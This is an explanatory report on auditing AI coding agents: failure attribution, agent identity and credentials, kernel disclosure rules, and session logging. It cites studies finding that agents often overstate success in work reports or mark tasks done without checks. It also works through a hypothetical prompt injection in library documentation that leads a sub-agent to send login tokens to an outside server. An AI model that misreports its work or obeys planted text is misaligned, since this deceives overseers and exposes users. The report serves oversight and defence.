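The safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to edit any file. The manager wrote the document before dividing up the work, and it set out what safe behavior required. Together, the safety lead and the document were the most reliable remedy in both tasks. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible.

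It is less certain why the remedy works than that it works. The researchers assigned the setups at random but only observed the testing and fixing, so they can't show that these behaviors caused the difference. In the recommender task, the same behaviors accounted for 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. All the models also came from one company. In the login replacement, a lead with authority over all three repositories might have tested a password change on the finished system. But the sepsis teams had a written safety goal, while nobody had told the login agent that a password change must end other logins.

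Longer chains also make it harder to tell where a failure began. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts mark the agent responsible and the decisive step. AI-based analysis of the complete record named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy for the step fell to 17%. Newer models may do better, but the right answer is not always clear. The experts' first judgements differed in many cases, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failed run can have several plausible causes. In the login example, pull requests 3 and 5 are both plausible causes.

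### Accurate summaries and wrong ones

If the log is missing after a run, an investigator may have only the agent's own account of what it did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations against the records of the work. They found that 162 of them (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

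Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the error. Of these, 69% overstated success. In one case, a user reported missing database tables, and the agent added code that it said would create them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code skipped every block of database commands because each began with a comment.

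Other research on how accurately agents describe their changes is more favorable. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests written by agents. The automatic score they used to detect mismatches missed nearly half of those that human annotators had marked in a test sample, so the true figure is probably higher. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally match their edits.

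These results are compatible because describing an edit is easier than establishing that it works. A description can list every changed file correctly and still be wrong about whether the edit solves the problem. It can also be accurate but unhelpful. The summary of pull request 6, that it deletes a table nothing reads any more, is true but would lead an investigator away from the cause.

### Developers' understanding and the structure of the code

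A developer who knows the system well can make up for a poor record. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short program themselves and produce another with an AI chat tool, then planted errors in both. On average, participants finished searching their own code 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the tool and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

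The programs were one method long and the participants had just finished them, so the experiment may understate the difference in a large system after several months. It also used a chat tool, which leaves more of the work to the person than an agent does. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 54 students in which those who built a website with a coding agent could recall and explain much less of it than those who used a chatbot. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' accounts, found that such gaps in understanding can go unnoticed as long as the code works and the tests pass.

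Whether agents also make the code itself harder to follow is less clear. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents extend their own programs through a series of new requirements, without access to their earlier conversations. They measured erosion, the concentration of complexity in a few functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function, and erosion is the share of total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose a program has one function of complexity 12 with 100 lines, and ten functions of complexity 3 with 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120, and the small ones have 3 × √16 = 12 each, or 120 in total, so erosion is 50%. In the experiment, erosion rose in 77% of the programs. Instructions to write clean code lowered erosion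 at the start but didn't slow its growth.

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) found no such decline in established projects. It compared 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that hadn't. Over the six months after adoption, the code grew by 12.8%, but the number of architectural smells, such as packages that depend on each other in a circle, hardly changed. The results may differ because these projects had existing structures and human maintainers, while the agents in *SlopCodeBench* started from nothing and worked alone.

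Neither measure would have revealed the login fault. Removing the session table and the old library probably simplified the account service's structure, but it also removed a safeguard.

### Were large systems ever fully explained?

Evidence suggests that nobody fully understood large software systems before agents either. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which warns about AI's effect on understanding, accepts that developers have long worked with incomplete knowledge spread across many people. Ghimire and Damian cite a study of 395 developers whose architecture documents were mostly incomplete and outdated. Older code also caused most of the rule violations that Ghimire and Damian found. A human team could have made the same eight edits and the same mistake.

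Agents make the explanation for a system-wide change harder to recover. Somebody who writes even messy code has to form some idea of how it works, but a developer who told an agent to "replace the login library" may never have known that the design moved to tokens. Agents also make it easy to change three repositories in one afternoon, so people have less time to notice the effect of one edit before the next.

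Agents could make changes easier to reconstruct, because a harness can record every command and file an agent used, which no company does for its programmers. But Chen and colleagues measured low accuracy with full records, which suggests that the decisive step is hard to find even in a complete log.

### STPA: looking for unsafe interactions in advance

Accidents without a broken part happened in other industries long before coding agents existed. Leveson's accident framework, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process based on a model of the process's state, and feedback keeps that model up to date. Losses can occur when every component works as designed but the controls between them are inadequate. For example, a customer who changes a leaked password is a controller. The page confirms the change, so the customer mistakenly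 believes the intruder is locked out, and no feedback corrects that belief.

Two methods apply the model, and guidance from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, recommends both. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for hazards before an accident. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw the controllers with their actions and feedback, ask how each action could be unsafe, and work out how that could come about. Falzone and Treynor Sloss give four ways in which an action can be unsafe. Here they are for one action in the example, cancelling a user's other logins when the password changes:

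| Type of unsafe action | In the login example |
|---|---|
| The system doesn't take a required action | The password changes, but old logins stay valid |
| The action is wrong or inadequate | The system cancels logins on the website but not in the administration tool |
| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The system cancels logins before saving the new password, so the intruder logs in again with the old one |
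| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The system cancels the first 100 logins and leaves the rest |

The top row describes the fault that occurred. Analysts could have found it without predicting any of the agent's edits, because the table starts from what the system has to do. They would then have written a requirement that a password change must end every other login, and the company could have given this requirement to the agent and tested it.

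### CAST: the login fault step by step

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) applies the same model after an accident. Leveson's 2019 handbook on the method divides the work into five parts.

The analysts begin by identifying the loss, which is an intruder's continued access to a customer's account, and the hazard, which is a login that stays valid after a password change. They also draw up a timeline of merges, deployments and the customer's password change, and list the questions it raises, such as why nobody noticed the fault for weeks.

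Next they draw the control structure. Managers set the rules for using agents, the developer instructs the agent, and the agent may direct sub-agents. Reviewers and automated tests control what reaches the main branch. The account service controls who is logged in, and the customer acts on that service through the change-password page.

In the third part, analysts ask why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time. The developer wanted a supported library and didn't know what else the old one did. The reviewers saw diffs that were correct on their own. The tests passed because each suite covered one repository, and pull request 7 had removed the tests for the old library. For the agent, analysts need the session log to answer the question. They can interview a developer about what he or she believed, but an agent questioned weeks later will produce a new explanation, which may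 not match what happened during the run.

They then look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole. Nobody was responsible for login behavior across the three repositories, and nobody had approved the move to tokens as a single decision. The company also had no feedback from the running system about logins that should have ended.

Finally, the company could add a way to cancel tokens, run a password-change test across all three repositories, and name an owner for login behavior. It could also count requests that use a token issued before the user's latest password change. That count should be zero, and it would have risen soon after the fault reached users. None of these measures requires the analysts to decide whether pull request 3 or 5 was the real cause.

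### What the methods cost and miss

Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that STPA at Google takes "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" and has uncovered hundreds of scenarios that could have led to failures. They advocate the method and don't compare it with other ways of spending the same time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests a trial with one or two people, and estimates that someone already working in system safety needs a few weeks to learn the method. Later analyses can reuse parts of the first. CAST also takes time for interviews and reading logs. With either method, a company has time to analyse its login system or a serious incident, but not every pull request in a growing review queue.

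Neither method guarantees a complete answer. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that no known hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that an analysis is valid only within the boundaries its analysts draw, and that a detailed one can give false confidence. If the company had analysed only the account service, it would have left out the website, where the logins first persisted.

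## Identifying the person and the agent behind a change

An investigator who wants to ask the developer why tokens replaced the session table must first learn that an agent made the change and which developer started its run. Every edit in the version history has a name attached, but people and programs can enter almost any name. The credentials the agent used are better evidence, though how much they reveal depends on decisions the company made before the run.

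### What a commit records about authorship

A Git commit names an author and a committer. The author is whoever supposedly wrote the edit, and the committer is whoever created the commit, such as a maintainer who applied a patch that a colleague sent by email. Git normally copies both names from settings on the user's computer and doesn't check them. If Maria, the developer in the login example, runs her agent on her laptop with her settings, the commit for pull request 3 names her as both author and committer.

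A commit message can end with trailers, which are lines that each contain a label and a value. The "Co-authored-by" trailer names an additional author. GitHub's cloud agent uses it to credit the person, while Claude Code by default uses it to credit the agent. A contributor uses "Signed-off-by" to certify that they have the right to submit the code, but this trailer is plain text, not a cryptographic signature. Anyone who prepares a commit can add, edit or delete any of these lines.

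Cryptographic signatures are much harder to fake. Software computes a signature from the commit's contents and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly this commit. An agent on Maria's laptop may well have that access if she has already unlocked the key. Merging can also replace the signature. When somebody squashes a pull request's commits into one on GitHub's website, GitHub creates the new commit and signs it with its own key. If the pull request contained five commits by the agent and a correction by Maria, the main branch no longer shows which lines were hers.

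Git can't prove who wrote the code, because the writing happens before Git records anything. A developer could paste in code from an AI chat window and sign the commit with a hardware key that requires her touch. The signature would be genuine, but nothing in the commit would show that an AI was involved.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The hosting platform checks an account's credentials and then records, in a separate log, which account pushed each commit. The table shows simplified entries that pull request 3 might leave under three arrangements.

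| Whose credentials the agent has | Entry in the platform's log | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's own | `actor=maria action=push repo=website` | Maria, her agent or a thief pushed the code |
| A shared service account's | `actor=build-bot action=push repo=website` | A program probably pushed it, but the entry doesn't identify the agent or the person who started it |
| The agent's own, linked to Maria | `actor=login-agent for=maria run=4417 action=push repo=website` | The login agent pushed it during run 4417, on authority from Maria |

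NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists, reports that giving agents a person's credentials has quickly become common. It is the easiest way to start, especially for developers who run agents on their own machines. The post warns that sharing credentials this way undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that people can't credibly deny what they did. A developer could blame an agent for a malicious edit the developer made, or be blamed for an agent's edit the developer never saw, and the log would look the same in both cases.

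A shared service account distinguishes changes made by programs from changes made by people. But if six developers had agents running when a push arrived, the log entry doesn't show whose agent made it. The company also can't block one misbehaving agent without revoking the credentials that all the others use.

In an interview in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says he would always give an agent its own identity. If the agent does a standing job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, it uses only that identity. If it does a task for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. Suppose Maria may merge code and read the customer database, while the login agent may only edit branches and open pull requests. When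 working for Maria, the agent can open pull requests but can't merge them or read customer data, as it could if it used her account.

Separate identities take more work, because the company has to register each agent, issue its credentials and withdraw them later. NIST's specialists note that a central register of identities is hard to maintain when agents run on local machines. Separate identities also work only if developers use them, and the platform's log won't show that Maria has gone back to letting an agent use her own login.

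### Short-lived credentials

Many agents carry an API key, a fixed string of characters that gives access to a service. The key does not prove who is using it, and neither does a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. Agents carry these secrets between tools and networks, and NIST adds that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. If a key is valid for a year and somebody copies it in March, an auditor has reason to doubt every later log entry made with it.

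A credential that expires after 15 minutes limits the period in doubt. If the company issues a new one for every run, the credential's identifier also shows which run it was issued for. But Thakker warns that the benefit is lost if the agent also holds a refresh token, which it can repeatedly exchange for new credentials.

Another protection, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a key so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The agent's software signs each request with a private key, and the service checks the signature against the key named in the token.

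The company also needs a way to decide which programs should get a credential. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, covers this step. Software on the machine checks properties of the program, such as which container it runs in, and issues it a short-lived cryptographic identity, so the agent doesn't need a stored password. This identity can show that an approved harness was running in the right place, but it doesn't by itself record the model or the instructions.

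The same approach works for commits. If each agent has its own signing key, a signature made with the login agent's key distinguishes its commits from Maria's. Maria and the other agents must not have access to that key, or they could sign their own work as the login agent's.

### Recording delegation from person to agent to sub-agent

A log that names only the last program to act doesn't show whose authority it had. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, has an extension called Token Exchange that can record the chain. Here is how it could work for pull request 3:

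1. Maria logs in and starts the task. An authorisation server issues a token that names Maria as the subject, the person for whom the work is done, and the login agent as the actor. It allows pull requests in all three repositories for one hour.
2. The login agent starts a sub-agent for the website and exchanges the token for a narrower one. Maria is still the subject, the sub-agent is now the actor, and the login agent is listed as the previous actor. The new token covers only the website.
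3. The sub-agent pushes its commit. The platform checks the token and logs all three names.

The standard treats previous actors as information only, so the platform uses the subject and the current actor to decide whether to allow the push. The previous actor is still useful to an auditor because it shows that the sub-agent got its task from the login agent and not directly from Maria.

A record of the person and the agent behind a change requires support from every program between them and the change. If the harness lets sub-agents use the main agent's token, the platform logs one actor for all of them. NIST's specialists mention newer specifications, such as Transaction Tokens, that aim to carry this information through long chains of people and agents and reduce the authority at each step.

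Even a complete chain contains only names and permissions. It can prove that Maria authorised pull requests in three repositories, but not that she wanted the session table removed or that she thought about any approval requests the agent sent her along the way. The NIST post compares such requests to the repeated login prompts that attackers use to wear people down until they press "allow".

### The confused deputy

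In 1988, Norm Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user asked it to save debugging output and gave the name of a billing file in that directory, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it had no means of detecting that it was using its own permission for someone else's purpose.

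For a coding agent, the misleading request can come from text it reads while working, which is called prompt injection. Suppose an attacker adds a sentence to the new login library's documentation telling AI agents to send a copy of every login token to an outside server. The sub-agent reads the page and adds code that does this to pull request 3. The log entry is the same as before. The token is valid, the signature matches the sub-agent's key, and the chain leads back to Maria, who doesn't know about the outside server.

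Limiting an agent to actions that both it and the user are allowed to take would have protected Hardy's billing file, because the user had no right to change it. This limit doesn't stop the attack on the login agent, since Maria and the agent are both allowed to edit the website. The agent mistakes an outsider's text for part of Maria's task, and the log records the outsider's request under her name.

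A company can keep secrets from an agent by using a proxy that holds the credentials and attaches them to the agent's requests. Thakker recommends this, but points out that a proxy that attaches credentials to any request is itself a confused deputy. An attacker who controls the agent can then use the credentials without stealing them. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, they also look identical in the other service's logs, which is the same problem that service accounts have.

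Narrow permissions reduce the damage. Thakker would let an agent propose infrastructure changes but not apply them, so that they go through the same review as a person's changes. A reviewer could then notice the outside server. After the attack, the evidence most likely to distinguish it from ordinary work is the text the agent read, which would be in the session log if it was recorded at all.

### NIST's work on agent identity

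NIST took up these problems in February 2026 with a concept paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security measures from commercial products. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a demonstration project and ask industry what it should cover. Many of their questions concern details that an auditor needs. They ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, how a company can bind an agent's actions to a person's authorisation, and how agents can log both their actions and their intent so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed.

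The paper doesn't answer these questions. It proposes a project to link each agent to specific users, link logged actions to the agent's identity, and track where prompts and other inputs came from. The standards under consideration include OAuth and SPIFFE, and software development is one of three possible use cases. The project would at first cover only agents inside an organisation, not external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore be of little help to open-source projects that receive code from strangers' agents.

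The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a November conference talk. The abstract still describes the demonstration as planned. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE's project web page, reports that the centre has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI). The project is meant to produce a practice guide with a worked example, but companies don't have one yet.

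There is already wide agreement that agents should have distinct, verifiable identities. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises responses to a separate NIST request about agent security, lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the supporters. It also found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies sell identity products, so their support is unsurprising, but NIST's own specialists reached the same view.

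### Disclosure rules in open-source projects

An open-source project can't issue credentials to its contributors' agents, because the contributors run them on their own machines. Many projects have to ask contributors to disclose AI help instead. The longest public argument about this took place in the Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system.

At a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025, the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the maintainers wanted disclosure of the tools used and a human accountable for every patch, and that Levin did not promise to enforce the policy. The policy, published with Linux 7.0 as the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, forbade agents to add "Signed-off-by" because only a human can legally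 make that certification. It also asked for an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the agent and model version.

By July 2026, several maintainers wanted to change the rule. Jeff Layton proposed dropping the trailer, in a patch to which Pinchart (2026) replied on the kernel's mailing list. Layton argued that not everyone followed the rule, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, objected that he already found the trailer useful for many patches. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled that it was meant to help the project find the commits involved if a court ruled that a model's output infringed copyright, or if a model turned out to favour a certain kind of security flaw.

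Christian Brauner's compromise patch, which Corbet circulated later that month, shortened the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM" (for large language model). A later version of the kernel's rules contains this wording. The shorter trailer still marked AI help but no longer identified the model, so it couldn't serve either of Corbet's purposes. Corbet also mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the trailers before applying patches.

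In October, Levin himself proposed removing the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Levin found the trailer in about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors hadn't heard of the rule, and others left the trailer out on purpose. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Under the current kernel rules, contributors are no longer asked to add the trailer, but agents still may not add sign-offs, and the human submitter is fully responsible for the code.

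LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report by the news site LWN that maintainers still want to know how a patch came about and would like the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, to explain it. This helps the reviewer, but the cover letter isn't normally part of the commit, so an investigator who starts from a faulty line years later also has to find the original email.

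Other projects have different rules. The Gentoo distribution of Linux banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, adopted a similar ban in 2025. Fedora, another Linux distribution, decided in 2025 to allow AI help if contributors disclose substantial use. Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects ban or heavily restrict AI-generated contributions, but gives no count. Like a disclosure rule, a ban relies on contributors' honesty, and it gives those who use AI anyway a stronger reason to hide it.

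### What a label is worth to an investigator

Levin's count can't show what share of AI-assisted commits had a label, because the total number of AI-assisted commits is unknown. If a share *a* of all commits had AI help and every label is correct, then 0.10/*a* of the assisted commits had a label. Among unlabeled commits, the share with AI help is (*a* − 0.10)/0.90.

| Commits with AI help | Assisted commits with a label | Unlabelled commits with AI help |
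|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% | 44% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 78% |

If half of the commits had AI help but few of those were labelled, an investigator who assumed unlabelled code was human work would be wrong almost half the time. A label is better evidence of AI help than a missing label is of human work, because few people have a reason to claim AI help falsely.

Detection doesn't reliably identify undisclosed AI use. Vlastimil Babka, a kernel maintainer, argued in July that nobody can enforce disclosure. A contributor can deny using AI, and Babka pointed out that even many signs of it in a patch are not definite proof. Researchers also have difficulty detecting undisclosed use, and the figures from Agarwal and colleagues leave it out too.

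LPAR argues that without the trailer, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused the kernel's defects. This was already hard because so many labels were missing. Comparing labelled and unlabelled commits would also give biased results, because people who follow disclosure rules may be more careful in other ways.

Even correct labels cover very different kinds of help. In the July discussion, one kernel developer suggested adding a comment to the trailer, with examples ranging from translating the commit message to having the AI do everything without understanding the result. Another asked how much help should require a label, and contrasted a patch generated from a single prompt with one that a person had reviewed carefully. Konstantin Ryabitsev, in a reply to Corbet's message, showed that an agent can add such details itself, for example "design, codegen, tests". Those details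 would be useful for the login replacement, where the agent's choice of design did the damage, but a reader would have to trust the agent's description of its own work.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks developers should understand their code whatever tools they used, and rejects rules against particular tools. That is a reasonable basis for accepting a patch, but it doesn't help someone who later learns that one model tends to leave old logins valid and needs a list of everything it wrote. Even an incomplete set of labels can help start that search, provided the labels name the model.

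A company can track agent-written code more reliably than the kernel project can, because it can make its harness add the label automatically and refuse pushes from agents without their own identity. It could then find nearly all the code from agents it knows about. The code it misses would mostly come from developers who run an agent under their own login, because these commits look like human work.

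## Recording what an agent did and protecting the record

Once investigators know that Maria's login agent pushed pull request 3 during run 4417, they next need to find out what happened in that run. If an error in the new library made the agent give up on the session table, only the session log would show it. How much the log helps depends on what the company recorded, where it kept the record, and whether anyone could have changed it since.

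### What a session log should contain

The table shows one event from the session log of run 4417, in which a sub-agent changes the website so that it checks tokens. The values are fictional.

| Field | Sample entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Run and event number | Run 4417, event 212 | Puts events in order and makes gaps visible |
| Time | 12 May 2026, 14:07:31 UTC | Lines the event up with merges and deployments |
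| Instruction | Maria, prompt 1: "replace the login library" | Links the edit to the request behind it |
| Agent | Website sub-agent, started by the login agent | Separates the work of several agents |
| Model | example-model 3.2 | Helps find other work by the same model |
| Harness | example-harness 5.8, settings version 91c0 | Identifies the tools and permissions the model had |
| Context read | `AGENTS.md`, version 7d1e; the library's token guide, saved copy; `check-login.ts`, version 04ab | Narrows down what could have influenced the choice |
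| Tool call | Edit `check-login.ts` | Shows what the agent tried to do |
| Result | Success; the file is now version c83f | Shows whether it happened |
| Approval | Automatic, under the rule "allow edits in website" | Shows whether a person saw the edit first |
| Stated reason | "The new library has no session table, so check the token" | Gives a lead to follow up |
| Commit | 5e2a, in pull request 3 | Leads to the code |

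The context field needs to contain exact versions or saved copies. If the log contains only the web address of the library's guide, the investigator may find different text there a month later. An attacker who had planted an instruction in the guide would have a strong reason to remove it.

A single event is rarely enough to explain what an agent did. The error that made the sub-agent avoid the session table might be event 180, which the sub-agent saw while working on something else. The log is therefore most useful when it covers the whole run, including attempts the agent abandoned.

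### Where to capture the log

A company can record an agent's work in five places, and each has blind spots.

| Capture point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text that the harness sends to the model, and the model's replies | Anything on the developer's machine that the harness never sent |
| Harness | Tool calls, approvals and sub-agents | Side effects of a command, and the work of other harnesses |
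| Developer's machine | Transcript files, settings and local instruction files | Runs on other machines, and files the developer has deleted |
| Operating system | Programs that ran, files they changed and network connections | The instruction and the reason |
| Repository | Commits, reviews and merges | Abandoned attempts, and most of what the agent read |

Suppose the sub-agent runs a command to install the new library. The harness logs the command and the text it printed. If the installation also ran a script that changed other files, an operating-system log may be the only record of those changes. But that log would show only that a program changed some files, without linking the changes to Maria's instruction.

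#### At the model provider

Anthropic's Compliance API lets business customers retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. In August 2026 it began returning transcripts of Claude Code sessions, a feature that Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes as a beta. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the company records each conversation on its servers as requests arrive, so customers install nothing on developers' machines. A transcript includes the prompts, the model's replies, its tool calls and the text of their results.

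It leaves out the system prompt, the tool definitions, and the model's "thinking" (the text generated before its visible reply). By default it also cuts off each tool input and result at 10,000 bytes, although an investigator can ask for up to about a megabyte. If the harness shortened the conversation to save space, a marker shows where. Another label appears when the harness sent Anthropic an earlier "reply" by the model that Anthropic can't match to any reply it captured. This label would help expose an edited conversation history.

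The documentation includes a short sample transcript that shows how to read such records. In the sample, a user asks for a fix to a failing test, and the agent reads the test file and then reports that it has updated it, but the transcript contains no edit. Anthropic probably shortened the sample for readability, but in a real investigation, an investigator would first ask about the missing edit.

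The Compliance API doesn't cover Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, use a developer's API key or go through another company's platform, such as Amazon Bedrock. Customers with the API switched on may still lack transcripts, because its activity feed is a separate record. The feed lists events such as logins and file uploads, but Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* confirms that it contains no prompts or replies.

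#### In the harness

Claude Code can also send events directly to a company's log server. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that this export is off until somebody configures it. Even then, it records the length of each prompt but not the text, and leaves out commands and file names unless the company turns on further settings.

With those settings on, the events include several details that a provider's transcript lacks. They record whether an automatic rule or the user approved a tool call, though not which rule. Every event has an identifier that ties it to the prompt that caused it, and when the agent makes a commit, the log includes the commit's identifier. Together, these identifiers provide the link between instruction and code that was missing from the login example.

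An optional beta feature called tracing records which agent started each sub-agent and how long each tool call waited for a permission decision. If a 300-line edit was approved after half a second, that is good evidence that nobody read it. A long wait doesn't show that someone did, because the developer may have been away.

The export shortens any tool argument longer than 512 characters, so the full text of a longer edit has to come from the repository. Developers can also turn the export off in their own settings unless an administrator locks that setting.

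#### On the developer's machine

The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) argues that provider transcripts leave out too much of what happens locally, such as the machine's configuration and any use of other companies' models. Security software on the machine can record processes and files, but it can't connect them to the agent's owner or purpose. The article promotes Token Security, which sells oversight of AI agents, but Anthropic's documentation confirms that Anthropic's transcripts don't show what happened on the device.

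The article also cites a survey of 418 IT and security professionals that Token Security commissioned. Of the respondents, 68% rated their visibility into AI agents as high, but 82% had discovered an agent in the past year that their security, IT or governance staff hadn't known about. Even if the sponsor's interest inflated these figures, a company can't configure logging for an agent it doesn't know about.

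### A shared vocabulary for agent logs

A company that uses agents from three vendors gets logs in three formats. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, has drafted common field names for AI agents. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation that can contain other spans. A span for the login agent's run could contain a span for each tool call and sub-agent.

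OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation it belongs to. It also has separate fields for the model the harness requested and the model that answered. These can differ if a provider substitutes another version, in which case an auditor who saw only the requested name would blame the wrong model.

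For a span that records the start of an agent, the conventions always require only two fields, the type of operation and the provider. Many others are required only under certain conditions, and the system instructions and messages are opt-in. A log can therefore follow the conventions without containing Maria's prompt. The field names may still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August.

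### Soei: comparing an agent's claims with its log

Good logs let people check whether an agent tested its work before handing it back. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026), who work at Intel, did this for 45 real sessions. They built a prototype that reads an existing agent's logs without controlling the agent. When the agent reports that its work is done, the prototype looks for separate evidence that it is.

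The sessions came from all the transcripts of GitHub Copilot's agent mode on the first author's workstation from April to October 2026. They contained 20,577 tool executions and 2,336 episodes, where an episode runs from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes. An episode counted as unverified if the log showed no check after the last code edit. Checks included running tests, building the program, running the edited script and opening the changed page in a browser.

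The first version of the software labelled 42.1% of the code-editing episodes unverified. The first author then inspected a random sample of 30 and found that ten were wrong, partly because the software had missed short commands that agents use to see whether code loads. After three revisions the share fell to 25.1%. In a last inspection, the software was right about 25 of 30 episodes it had labelled unverified and 29 of 30 it had labelled verified. Khan and K S used these error rates to correct the result:

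0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

The first product estimates the episodes that the software correctly labelled unverified, and the second adds the unverified ones it missed. The corrected estimate is 23.4% (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked as completed after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the completion mark.

These numbers come from one developer and one product, and the person who inspected the samples also wrote the rules. The developer may have tested code by hand outside the agent, which the log wouldn't record. An episode also counts as unverified if the agent ran every test and then corrected a comment in the code. But the prototype detects only that a check ran, not whether it passed, so some "verified" episodes may have ended with a failing test. The study shows a gap large enough to matter, but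 another team's rate could be quite different.

Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks. Agents mostly ran the changed program (40.3%) or looked at the result in a browser (20.5%). These checks can be sensible, but they usually leave nothing in the repository for others to rerun, so an auditor who has only the repository would not know they took place.

The prototype also looked for work that continued from one session to another. One rule links two sessions if the second starts within ten minutes of the first one's end. This rule found six of the 24 pairs in which one session read a file that another had changed. The median gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. If Maria's eight pull requests came from several sessions over a fortnight, an investigator would do better to trace shared files than to rely on session times. The file method also makes errors, because the prototype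 compares file locations and not contents, so it can link two sessions even if somebody replaced the file in between.

Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 (1.1%) had no recorded success, which also supports keeping a tool call and its result as separate fields. A log of requests alone would include 40 edits that may never have happened.

### Soei's four governance questions

Khan and K S argue that before a company gives agents more autonomy, its records should be able to answer four questions about any change:

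1. **Accountability:** Which agent, session and model produced this exact version, and on whose instruction?
2. **Assurance:** What independent evidence shows that the change works, and is the evidence newer than the change?
3. **Auditability:** Can the company show that the record is complete and unaltered, and can it replay the context of the decision exactly?
4. **Containment:** Did sensitive data enter the record or leave the machine?

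To provide assurance, the record should show which version of the code the tests ran on, as well as whether they passed. If a sub-agent tests `check-login.ts` and then edits it again, the earlier result applies only to the previous version.

The prototype only partly resolves the question about auditability. It can detect many alterations, but it can't prove that nothing is missing. Its "replay" repeats its own analysis of the stored events, which gave identical results both times. It keeps no prompts, file contents or command output, so it can't recreate the input the model was given.

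Khan and K S propose making an agent's autonomy depend on the answers to these four questions. For agents that build on one another's work, they suggest that at least 95% of completed tasks should have supporting evidence. In their sessions, 42.2% of to-do items had it. They haven't tested whether meeting the target would prevent failures. None of the four questions covers why the agent chose a particular design, which is also the hardest thing to determine from a log.

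### Log messages inside the software

A session log ends with the agent's run, so after deployment engineers depend on messages produced by logging statements in the software. Suppose the old login library wrote "password changed, 3 other logins ended" after each password change. Those messages would have stopped when pull request 5 reached users, and an engineer could have used their absence to date part of the fault. This works only if someone writes the logging statements, and in an agent's pull request that is usually the agent.

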